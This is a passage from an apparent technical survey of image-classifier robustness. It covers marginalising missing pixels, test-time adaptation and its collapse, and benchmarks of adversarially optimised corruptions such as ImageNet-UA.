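Averaging before the activation function can give a different result from averaging after it. Suppose a filter's output before the activation function would be −2 under one filling and 2 under another, and both are equally likely. Filling in the average pixel values gives an output of 0, which stays 0 after the activation function. Averaging after the activation function gives (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which preserves some evidence for the pattern.

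MisConv only partly marginalises over the missing pixels. It averages after the first layer, while the optimal rule averages the final class probabilities. The later layers are nonlinear, so the two can give different answers.

Przewięźlikowski and colleagues removed a randomly placed square covering a quarter of each image, in both training and testing. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

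| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill with zeros | 91.0 | 67.9 | 70.9 |
| Fill with zeros and mark the gaps | 92.5 | 49.3 | 56.3 |
| Fill from similar training images | 87.5 | 52.3 | 66.0 |
| Skip missing pixels and rescale (partial convolution) | 92.0 | 37.6 | 52.2 |
| Fill with a generative model (ACFlow) | 90.8 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Fill once from MisConv's own Gaussian mixture | 92.3 | 72.0 | 71.6 |
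| MisConv | 93.1 | 75.7 | 72.2 |
| Complete images | 99.0 | 88.9 | 81.1 |

The most useful comparison is with a single filling from the same Gaussian mixture, because it isolates the effect of averaging. Averaging raised accuracy by 3.7 points on SVHN but by less than one point on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Marking the missing pixels lowered accuracy on SVHN and CIFAR-10, although it had helped LeNet on MNIST, so it is worth testing classifiers with and without the marks.

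MisConv's accuracy depends heavily on how well the estimated distribution fits the missing pixels. When Przewięźlikowski and colleagues fitted one Gaussian mixture to the whole dataset, instead of using a network to estimate a mixture for each image, accuracy fell to 55.4 percent on SVHN and 64.0 percent on CIFAR-10, both lower than when the missing pixels were filled with zeros.

Because the gaps in the training and test images had the same size and shape, this experiment doesn't test unseen deletions. The closest thing to such a test was running the same networks on complete images. MisConv scored 98.6 percent on MNIST, 86.0 on SVHN and 76.9 on CIFAR-10, and filling with zeros scored 98.4, 84.3 and 76.1.

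### Recent circuits and larger photographs

*Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) is a book-length treatment of probabilistic circuits. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) uses a circuit to compress images into a short code, from which a decoder rebuilds them. The circuit marginalises any missing pixels. After training on complete images, the system still produced recognisable reconstructions when many pixels were missing, while the output of ordinary neural networks became blurred and eventually unrecognisable. The tests included random deletions of up to 95 percent of pixels, missing bands and missing central squares, and they measured reconstruction quality rather than classification accuracy.

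*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* instead places a circuit after a neural network. The network recognises attributes of the object, and the circuit infers the class from them. The circuit models a few attributes rather than thousands of pixels, but it can't marginalise pixels missing from the network's input.

Predictive coding networks fill in missing pixels while they classify the image. In *Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025), the missing pixels start at zero, and the network repeatedly adjusts them along with its internal values. The paper tests images with 10 to 90 percent of their pixels missing and allows 600,000 adjustment steps to make sure the network settles, whereas a circuit needs one pass for the same image.

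For large photographs, an engineer can also approximate the sum with an image generator. The optimal rule under MAR uses the following probability:

P(y | visible pixels) = sum over missing values of P(missing values | visible pixels) × P(y | complete image)

The generator draws several completions at random, an ordinary classifier labels each one, and the program averages the class probabilities. This is a form of multiple imputation. In the two-pixel example, the generator should set the second pixel to 1 in 64 percent of its draws. The classifier gives class A a probability of 86 percent when the second pixel is 1 and 25 percent when it is 0. The average is 64 percent, which matches the exact answer.

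This approach works with any generator that can fill gaps, including diffusion models, but the completions have to vary as much as the real possibilities do. If the generator always paints the same plausible object, using many completions is no better than using one. Each completion also requires running both the generator and the classifier, so the approach suits a few important images better than a video stream.

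### Conditions for using marginalisation

Marginalisation is most useful when hardware or transmission faults delete pixels for reasons unrelated to the scene, and the system can identify the missing pixels. A camera owner can find dead pixels by photographing a plain surface, and a program that receives image data can record which blocks never arrived. A leaf or sticker on the lens is harder to handle because another program has to detect its outline first.

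Detecting missing pixels from their values can break the MAR condition. If a dead pixel reads as 0 and a program marks every 0 as missing, then pixels that are actually black are also marked as missing because of their value, as in the example where marginalising chose the wrong class. Using a fixed list of dead pixels avoids this problem.

The method also needs a model that fits the images well. A model can classify complete images accurately and still give poor probabilities for partly hidden ones, so engineers should test it by deleting pixels from validation images in several patterns and comparing the results with those of a network trained on images with varied gaps. If the generative classifier does worse on patterns that neither model trained on, its theoretical advantage is of no practical use.

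Blur and fog change nearly every pixel, so marking all the changed pixels as missing would leave almost nothing to classify. In principle, a generative classifier could instead sum over all the clean images that could have produced a foggy one. That would require the probability of each clean image producing the observed foggy one, so the engineer would need a model of the fog. The classifier would then lose the advantage of not having to know how the damage arose.

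The classification results above come from small images, mostly digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. They don't show that an exact circuit can match a modern network on full-size photographs. For those, the easiest starting point is to train an existing network on images with gaps of many sizes and shapes, leaving at least one shape out of training for the final test.

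## Adapting the classifier to a corruption after deployment

The training methods described so far all finish before the classifier is deployed. Test-time adaptation updates a trained classifier while it is in use, using the unlabeled images it receives. For example, a classifier can adapt to fog using the thousands of foggy images a roadside camera sends in a row. This requires neither the original training images nor advance knowledge of the corruption. It can raise accuracy by more than ten percentage points, but it can also make a working classifier unusable.

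### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

ResNet-50 and many other networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which put the network's internal values (features) on a common scale. For each feature z, the layer subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ. It then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

output = γ × (z − μ)/σ + β

A finished network normally keeps the μ and σ of its training images, although a corruption can change both. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, estimated them again from a batch of n corrupted images and mixed the result with the training values:

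μ = N/(N + n) × μ_train + n/(N + n) × μ_batch

σ² = N/(N + n) × σ²_train + n/(N + n) × σ²_batch

The layer weights the training values as if they came from N extra images. With N = 0, it uses only the batch values.

Suppose a feature responds to fur, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on the training images. A clean photograph of a cat gives 14, which normalises to (14 − 10)/4 = 1. Fog halves every value and adds 1, so the cat now gives 8. With the training statistics, this normalises to (8 − 10)/4 = −0.5, as if the picture had less fur than average. The foggy batch has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so its own statistics restore the value to (8 − 6)/2 = 1. Mixing the two sets of statistics with N = 16 and n = 48 gives a mean of 7 and a variance of 7, which partially corrects the value to 0.38.

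### Minimising entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjust γ and β. Their method, Tent, makes the classifier more confident, as measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities p₁, …, p_C for the C classes:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_C log p_C)

With two classes and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. For each batch, Tent does the following:

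1. Recompute μ and σ from the batch alone, and output the predictions.
2. Compute the gradient of the average entropy with respect to every γ and β, which make up less than 1 percent of the network's parameters.
3. Move them a small step η in the direction that lowers the entropy: γ ← γ − η × ∂H/∂γ, and likewise for β. The next batch uses the new values.

Minimizing prediction entropy can work because confident predictions on corrupted images are more often right than uncertain ones. But entropy doesn't depend on which class gets the high probability, so an update can strengthen a wrong prediction as easily as a right one. A classifier that gives every image the same label with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible.

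### Early gains, and why they need a separate column

The table shows the mCE, in percent, that Schneider and colleagues measured on ImageNet-C for ResNet-50 with recomputed statistics. In the last column, each estimate of the statistics used 50,000 images for the network with ordinary training and 4,096 for the others.

| Training | Fixed | Adapted on 8 images | Adapted on thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
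| Ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

Tent lowered the average error further, to 44.0 percent, compared with 49.9 percent for recomputed statistics alone and 50.2 percent for a fixed network trained with ANT. But when Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the error rose from 71.3 to 79.8 percent.

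These scores are not comparable with those of a fixed classifier, which labels each image on its own. The adapted classifier receives a batch in which every image has the same corruption at the same severity, so the corruption is no longer unseen when the classifier labels most of them. Adaptation can also change how training methods rank. ANT beats AugMix when both networks are fixed but loses to it after adaptation. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the fixed score alongside scores for adaptation on eight images and on the full set. The batch size, the order of the images and any resets between corruptions can also affect the result, so they belong in the report too.

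Better training can make adaptation unnecessary. Recomputing the statistics changed the mCE of one network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images from 51.7 to 51.6 percent, and worsened that of a larger one from 45.7 to 47.3 percent. Without adaptation, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe and the filter selection of Yang and colleagues reached 61.5 percent, slightly better than the ordinary network with adaptation.

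### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have similar accuracy on ImageNet-C, the standard test. *DOME* (2026) reports 66.7 percent, compared with 66.4 percent for DeYO and 66.3 percent for FOA, two earlier methods. These accuracies depend on the underlying network as well as the adaptation, so they are only meaningful when compared with the same network's accuracy without adaptation.

Computing time can remove much of an advantage. *MIRA* (2026) tested ResNet-50 in two ways, first letting the classifier adapt to every batch and then sending batches at the speed of an unadapted network, so that a slow method misses some of its updates. Tent's accuracy fell from 42.7 to 39.0 percent. MIRA's own method fell from 45.0 to 39.9 percent, which cut its lead from 2.3 points to 0.9. (These accuracies are lower than in the original Tent test probably because many later tests use only severity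 5.)

Adapting a classifier can also make its confidence less reliable. An operator who wants to pass uncertain images to a person needs confidence to match accuracy, so that predictions made with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between the two. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that this error tripled while Tent adapted to Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, because the classifier became overconfident.

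Their remedy, Style Invariance as a Correctness Likelihood (SICL), replaces the classifier's stated confidence with a test of how stable the label is. The mean m and standard deviation d of each feature map (the grid of values from one filter) in the first layer mostly reflect style, such as overall contrast. SICL makes 20 versions of the image by adding random noise to m and d:

f′ = (d + δε₁) × (f − m)/d + (m + δε₂)

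Here f is the original feature map, ε₁ and ε₂ are random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution, and δ sets the strength of the change. SICL also makes versions with damaged content, by adding noise to (f − m)/d and leaving m and d alone. The new confidence is:

confidence = (share of style versions that keep the label) × (1 − share of content versions that keep the label)

If 18 of 20 style versions keep the label and 18 of 20 content versions get a different one, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a classifier that gives every image the same label, the confidence is 1 × 0 = 0.

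Nam and colleagues report that SICL's calibration error is on average 13 points lower than that of conventional methods, but this average includes some very weak competitors. On ImageNet-C, SICL's average calibration error was 10.7 percent when the corruption stayed the same and 8.4 percent when it changed, compared with 14.8 and 10.9 percent for the best alternative. SICL needs no labels or training, but the network has to process every extra version of an image. It doesn't change the predicted labels, so it can show that a classifier is failing but can't correct its predictions.

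### Batches that mislead the classifier

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces many failures of test-time adaptation to small batches, uneven classes and mixed corruptions, all of which distort the batch statistics. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) still uses all three as its hard test settings.

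A mean computed from a few images is unreliable. Without the training statistics (N = 0), ResNet-50 needed about eight images per batch to do better than the fixed network, and batches of 32 achieved most of the gain. With N = 16, even a batch of one image lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 71.4 percent. Schneider and colleagues suggest an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. If the same image gets different labels when batched with different images, that is a sign of trouble.

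Accuracy suffers more when images arrive one class at a time. If every image in the foggy batch shows a cat, the batch mean of the fur feature is about 8, and subtracting it removes the evidence of fur. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured this in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They recomputed the statistics and averaged the predictions for each image and its mirror image. This worked well with mixed classes, but when images arrived class by class, accuracy was 22.6 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for the unchanged network. A likely sign of this problem is that the unchanged network predicts the same label many times in a row while the adapted network's predictions vary.

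When a batch contains a mix of corruptions, its mean and standard deviation suit none of its images. If half the images in the example are clean and half foggy, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation about 3.7. The clean cat then normalises to 1.6 and the foggy one to 0, although both should be 1. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, adaptation lowered the error only from 61.1 to 60.9 percent. If the gain returns once engineers group the images by camera or by time, mixing was the reason adaptation had stopped helping.

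Group normalisation and layer normalisation avoid this dependence by computing their statistics from a single image. Niu and colleagues found networks with these layers more stable under all three conditions. But minimising entropy on images with severe Gaussian noise still made a ResNet-50 with group normalisation give every image the same label.

### Collapse over time

Short tests can miss this failure. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced Continually Changing Corruptions, streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption fades out as another grows. It defines collapse as accuracy below that of the unadapted network. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent at three levels of difficulty. EATA is a version of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive predictions and keeps the parameters near their original values. The RDumb method uses similar filtering and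 restores the original network every 1,000 batches. ROID, a later method, repeatedly blends the original parameters back in. The two ROID rows come from *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026), whose unadapted network scored almost the same as the one in the first row.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
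| Recomputed statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Recomputing the statistics never caused a collapse, because it starts afresh with each batch and errors can't build up. Tent keeps its changes from one batch to the next, so wrong answers reinforce one another. Newer methods and networks have not removed this danger. On a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), Lim and colleagues found that REM, a method from 2025, raised accuracy from 54.9 to 66.2 percent on the easy streams but lowered it from 14.8 to 11.0 percent on the hard ones.

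The clearest sign of collapse is that the classifier assigns most inputs to a few classes. Average entropy also falls close to zero, so rising confidence may signal collapse when accuracy is unknown. Niu and colleagues saw the size of the gradient jump and then drop almost to zero as collapse began. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the network's features suddenly become highly correlated.

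### An adversary in the batch

Adaptation lets one person's images affect the labels given to another person's images. If an attacker supplies a share q of the batch, the mean of a feature moves by q times the difference between the attacker's average value and everyone else's. Suppose 8 of the 64 images in the foggy batch come from an attacker and give the fur feature a value of 30. The mean rises from 6 to 9 and the standard deviation from 2 to about 8.2. The cat's image is unchanged, but its fur feature now normalises to −0.1 instead of 1.

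How much an attacker's images reduce a real network's accuracy on the rest of the batch depends on how far they can shift the network's features. A tester can measure this by replacing a growing share of each batch with attack images and scoring only the untouched ones. Using the median instead of the mean limits how much a minority of attack images can affect a single batch. Entropy minimisation adds a further risk because its changes to γ and β remain after the attacker's images have gone.

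### When to adapt, and with what safeguards

Adaptation is worth trying when all of these conditions hold:

- The fixed classifier makes too many errors on the corrupted images.
- The corruption lasts for many images, and the classes arrive well mixed.
- Batches contain at least 32 images, or the layers mix in the training statistics.
- Nobody with a reason to cause errors can submit images.

The first condition matters because adaptation can harm a classifier that already handles the corruption well. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, Zhang and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics raised average accuracy from 57.5 to 78.0 percent but lowered accuracy on JPEG compression from 73.1 to 71.4 percent. A factory camera with a dirty lens may meet all four conditions, while an upload filter fails the last. Recomputing the statistics is the safer starting point, and entropy minimisation should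 replace it only if it is more accurate on labelled images.

Engineers should run a frozen copy of the original classifier alongside the adapted one. When the two agree on an image, they are both right or both wrong, so only the images on which they disagree need labels. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 1,000 images, and a person labels a random 50 of those. If the adapted copy is right on 30 and the frozen copy on 12, the estimated gain is 200/1,000 × (30 − 12)/50, or 7.2 percentage points of accuracy, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. A reasonable rule is to use the adapted copy only if the gain exceeds two standard errors, and to repeat the check when conditions change.

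Zhang and colleagues automated this kind of choice with PORTAL, which stops collecting labels once more labels could not change the decision. On PACS with images arriving class by class, it scored 51.3 percent, slightly above the unchanged network. In tests with a few labels per batch, choosing cautiously between the copies reduced a loss of 11.3 points to 0.4 on VLCS, another image collection, but also reduced a possible gain of 1.4 points to 0.6 on ImageNet-C.

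**Resets.** Restoring the original parameters every 1,000 batches is simple, but *RDumb++* (2026) points out that a fixed schedule can discard useful adaptation or reset the classifier only after it has collapsed. Lim and colleagues instead average the classifier's raw class scores over each batch, convert them to probabilities p, and compute the sum of p × log p. With 1,000 classes, this sum is −6.9 when the predictions spread evenly and −2.3 when they fall equally on ten classes. When the sum rises above its moving average, they reset the layers nearest the output, and they include deeper layers when the excess is larger. On a hard stream whose corruptions changed at irregular times, fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5 to 16.0 percent, while these adaptive resets raised it to 21.6 percent.

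The 2023 method of Niu and colleagues restores the original parameters when the moving average of entropy falls below a small threshold. SICL can also check individual images, and a person can review those with low scores. Neither check can show that a confident classifier is right, so engineers still need to compare it with the frozen copy on labelled images.

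## Attacking the classifier with corruptions optimised against it

A fog program can draw a different random cloud over each photograph, and a classifier that correctly classifies most of the foggy images gets a high score. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can instead adjust the cloud's shape and thickness until the classifier fails, using projected gradient descent (PGD), the same method that finds harmful pixel changes.

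### How errors on noise predict errors close by

The link between random and chosen changes is easiest to work out for Gaussian noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* starts with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. Take a clean image at distance d from the boundary and add noise of standard deviation s to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s, however many pixels the image has. The classifier errs when this number exceeds d, which happens with probability m = Φ(−d/s), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. Solving for the distance gives:

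d = −s × Φ⁻¹(m)

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, s is 0.1 and the error rate m is 1 percent. Then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is s times the square root of the number of pixel values, which is about 39 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The classifier is right on 99 percent of random changes of that length, but a change about 170 times shorter can make it misclassify the image.

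Lowering the error rate on noise moves the boundary away only slowly:

| Error rate on noise with s = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.13 |
| 1 percent | 0.23 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

By comparison, changing every pixel value by 4/255, a common bound for attacks on ImageNet, gives a total length of 6.1.

The error rate determines the exact distance from the clean image to the nearest error when the boundary is flat. A curved boundary could leave the clean image much farther from any error. Suppose the errors all lie outside a sphere centred on the clean image, and only 1 percent of the noisy images fall outside it. The nearest error is then about 39 away from the clean image. The noisy images are still close to errors, because nearly all of them lie just inside the sphere, and half are within about 0.16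 of an error.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far noisy images can typically be from an error, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. If a classifier's error rate m under Gaussian noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −s × Φ⁻¹(m) of an error, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A flat boundary gives the largest median distance possible at that error rate.

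The paper's experiments suggest that real networks are close to the flat case even for clean images. For each test image, the researchers found the noise strength that caused a 1 percent error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. In one example, noise with s = 0.08 made an ImageNet network label a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1 percent of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.25 away, and PGD found one at 0.19. When PGD could target any wrong label, it found an error at only 0.024, where the network labelled the panda "indri", a kind of lemur.

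The theorem also applies to the settings of a corruption program if the program draws them from independent Gaussian distributions. Suppose a snow program has 1,000 such settings, each with a standard deviation of 1, and 1 percent of random snowfalls fool the classifier on a photograph. Then at least half of random snowfalls have settings within a distance of 2.33 of one that fools the classifier, which is short compared with the typical distance of about 45 between two random snowfalls.

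### Optimising snow, fog and warps

Kang and colleagues built a benchmark of such attacks, ImageNet-UA (the letters stand for "unforeseen adversaries"). Each attack is a program A(x, δ) that applies a corruption with settings δ to an image x. The program is differentiable, which means that PGD can calculate how a small change to each setting would affect the classifier's loss. A test of this kind has five steps:

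1. Choose a differentiable corruption that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Limit the settings with an l-infinity or l2 bound, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The bound applies to the settings, so the pixels themselves may change a great deal.
3. Start from random settings and use PGD to raise the loss, keeping δ within the bound.
4. Show people a sample of the results and check that they can still name the object.
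5. Repeat the search for several values of ε.

The first version of the benchmark included five attacks that change the image in visible ways:

- **Fog** uses an algorithm that normally draws clouds from random numbers. The attack chooses the numbers.
- **Snow** scatters flakes over the picture and adjusts the brightness of each one.
- **Gabor** covers the picture with a striped noise pattern and adjusts the numbers that generate it.
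- **JPEG** alters the compressed form of the image, then decodes it back into pixels.
- **Elastic** moves each pixel a short distance. It smooths the movements so that neighbouring pixels shift together, which warps the object without breaking it up.

As with pixel noise, the effects of random snow mostly cancel out, while those of optimised snow add up. Suppose 400 flakes fall on an image, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. At full brightness, half the flakes would each raise a linear classifier's score by 0.01, and the other half would each lower it by the same amount. Random brightness typically moves the score by about 0.06. An attacker can set the 200 flakes that lower the score to 1 and the others to 0, which lowers the score by 2. The attacker's snow is no heavier, since its total brightness is about 200 in both cases.

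Real networks show the same contrast. The table gives results for ResNet-50 trained in different ways. The two middle columns show average accuracy, in percent, on eight of the benchmark's attacks, first with random settings and then with optimised ones. The mCE on ImageNet-C is also in percent, and lower is better. Mixup trains the network on blends of two photographs.

| Training | Random settings | Optimised settings | mCE, ImageNet-C |
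|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 1.6 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 3.5 | 65.7 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 3.0 | 61.1 |
| Mixup | 59.9 | 4.8 | 69.2 |
| Adversarial, l2 bound 5 | 43.2 | 13.9 | 89.0 |
| Adversarial, l-infinity bound 8/255 | 40.6 | 10.0 | 85.1 |

With random settings, the three augmentation methods do best and adversarial training does worst, as on ImageNet-C. Optimising the settings reverses this order. ImageNet-C is therefore a poor guide to which network will resist an attacker, even when the attacker uses familiar corruptions such as snow. In another comparison, the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which did very well on ImageNet-C, scored 1.8 percent on the optimised attacks, while CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, scored 6.0 percent.

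The low scores would mean little if the attacks made the objects unrecognisable, so Kang and colleagues asked people to pick the right label from a list and took the majority answer of four people for each image. People were right on 95.4 percent of clean images and about 91 percent of attacked ones. They were right on 90 percent of the snow images. They did worst on Glitch, an attack that shifts the colours in horizontal bars, where they were right on 80.2 percent of images and marked 16 percent as corrupted or ambiguous. The study covered only the middle of three strengths, so anyone who uses the highest strength needs to repeat it.

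### UAR and mUAR

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, which makes raw accuracies difficult to compare. The original benchmark adjusted for this with a score called UAR. Testers run an attack at six sizes, ε₁ to ε₆, and calculate:

UAR = 100 × [Acc(ε₁) + … + Acc(ε₆)] / [ATA(ε₁) + … + ATA(ε₆)]

Acc is the classifier's accuracy under the attack. ATA, or adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy reached by networks trained on that attack. A UAR of 100 means that the classifier resists an unfamiliar attack about as well as a network trained on it. Corruption error on ImageNet-C also divides by a reference score, but that score comes from an old, weak network.

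For snow on ImageNet-100, the ATA values at the six sizes were 84.0, 81.1, 77.7, 65.6, 59.5 and 41.2 percent, which add up to 409.1. A classifier with accuracies of 70, 60, 40, 15, 5 and 1 percent at those sizes would have a sum of 191 and a UAR of 46.7. Because the formula divides one sum by the other, a size at which even the specially trained network has low accuracy has little effect on the score.

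The mean UAR (mUAR) averages six attacks: the five visible ones and an l1 attack, which limits the sum of all the pixel changes. It leaves out l-infinity and l2 attacks so that defenders can train on those and still be tested on attacks they haven't trained on. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an mUAR of 14.0. Training with an l-infinity bound of 4 brightness levels raised it to 42.3. The table gives results for other bounds, including joint training on both kinds of attack. All bounds are for pixel values from 0 to 255.

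| Training attack and bound | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR, l-infinity | UAR, l2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| l2, 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| l2, 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| l2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| l2, 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
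| Both, 8 and 2,400 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |
| Both, 16 and 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Measured by mUAR, an l-infinity training bound of 8 is better than one of 16 or 32, because the networks trained at the larger bounds specialised in l-infinity changes and became worse at resisting the other attacks. A tester who used only l-infinity attacks would prefer the larger bounds. Training with an l2 bound worked better and improved resistance to every attack except fog.

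Augmentation without adversarial search gave smaller gains. For networks trained on the full ImageNet, AugMix raised ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2. The network's UAR rose from 11.9 to 24.7 on snow and from 15.8 to 28.6 on fog, but stayed at 1.8 on JPEG. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its mUAR only from 13.4 to 19.0.

These scores may overstate every classifier's robustness. In the original tests, each attack had to produce one particular wrong label, chosen at random. An attacker who will accept any mistake has an easier task, as the panda example shows.

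### The 2023 version

In a 2023 revision with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks. Eight of them form the main test: JPEG, Elastic, Snow, Gabor, Glitch, Wood (which overlays rings like wood grain), Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) and Pixel (uneven pixelation). Engineers may use the other 11, which now include Fog, to tune a defence, just as they use validation corruptions. The main score, UA2, is the average accuracy on the eight attacks at medium strength, so it doesn't require a specially trained reference network for each attack.

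The table shows accuracy in percent. ViT-base is a vision transformer, ConvNeXt-V2 is a modern convolutional network, and DINOv2 is a transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. The last column shows the lowest accuracy across the eight attacks.

| Network | Clean | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Snow | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
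| ResNet-50, l-infinity 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, l2 bound 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| ViT-base, l-infinity 4/255 | 76.8 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, not adversarial | 87.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, not adversarial | 86.1 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 14.2 | 14.2 |

Kang and colleagues recommend l2 training as a stronger baseline than l-infinity training, but for the two ResNet-50 networks in the table, the entire difference comes from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the averages are 10.2 percent for l2 training and 10.4 percent for l-infinity training. On this evidence, an engineer who doesn't expect attacks on the compressed image has little reason to prefer l2 training.

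Larger and newer networks scored higher even without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2, which added pretraining without labels and a new normalisation layer to ConvNeXt, raised UA2 from 10.6 to 19.1 percent at 198 million parameters. But the same networks failed completely against small l-infinity changes. These results date from 2023, so they don't show how well current networks do.

UA2 also overstates how accurate a classifier would be against a real attacker, because it averages accuracy over the eight attacks. An attacker who can use any of them will choose whichever works on each image, so accuracy can't be higher than the figure in the last column. For ResNet-50 with l2 training, that figure is 0.3 percent, compared with a UA2 of 13.9 percent. Testers should therefore also report the share of images that are still classified correctly under every attack.

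### Training on several attacks at once

The most direct way to prepare for an unknown attack is to train on several known ones. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh studied this approach in 2019. In one version, the training program runs every attack on each image and trains on whichever result has the highest loss:

min over θ of E[ max over attacks A of max over δ of ℓ(f(A(x, δ)), y) ]

Training against several attacks assumes that the unseen attack resembles at least one of them, or that a network that resists them all has learned something more general. The original ImageNet-UA results give little support for the second assumption. Joint training on l-infinity and l2 attacks took twice the computation of l2 training, but raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9.

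Training for one attack can also interfere with training for another. ResNet-50 had a UAR of 91 against Elastic when trained on large Elastic changes alone, but the best result with joint training on Elastic and l-infinity changes was 65. Joint training with l1 changes had a similar effect, with a best UAR of 72 against l1, compared with 87 for training on l1 alone.

A linear classifier shows why one set of weights may not suit two attacks. Suppose each image of one class has one strong value of 4 and 100 weak values of 1. Images of the other class have the same values with a minus sign, and the classifier predicts the class from the sign of a weighted sum. One attacker can change every value by up to 2, and another can make changes that total up to 8. A classifier that uses only the strong value resists the first attacker, because 4 − 2 is still positive, but the second attacker can push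 that value down to −4. A classifier that adds up the weak values starts at 100 and loses at most 8 to the second attacker, but the first can reduce every weak value to −1, which brings the sum to −100.

Mixing the two doesn't help. If the strong value has a weight of a and each weak value has a weight of 1, the score is 4a + 100. The first attacker lowers it to 2a − 100, which is positive only if a is above 50. The second uses its whole budget on the strong value and lowers the score to 100 − 4a, which is positive only if a is below 25. No choice of a satisfies both conditions. A deep network is more flexible than a linear one, but the results for Elastic and l1 changes suggest it faces similar conflicts.

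More elaborate training did better on CIFAR-10. The Meta Noise Generator learns which noise to add during training so that the network resists several lp attacks. The table compares it, in percentages, with other methods on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. PixMix is an augmentation method that mixes photographs with patterns such as fractals.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
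| Ordinary | 95.8 | 7.4 |
| l-infinity 8/255 | 86.5 | 39.8 |
| Meta Noise Generator | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| l-infinity 8/255, second version | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| Second version with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| l-infinity 4/255 with 50 million generated images | 92.4 | 51.5 |
| l2 0.5 with 50 million generated images | 95.2 | 51.2 |

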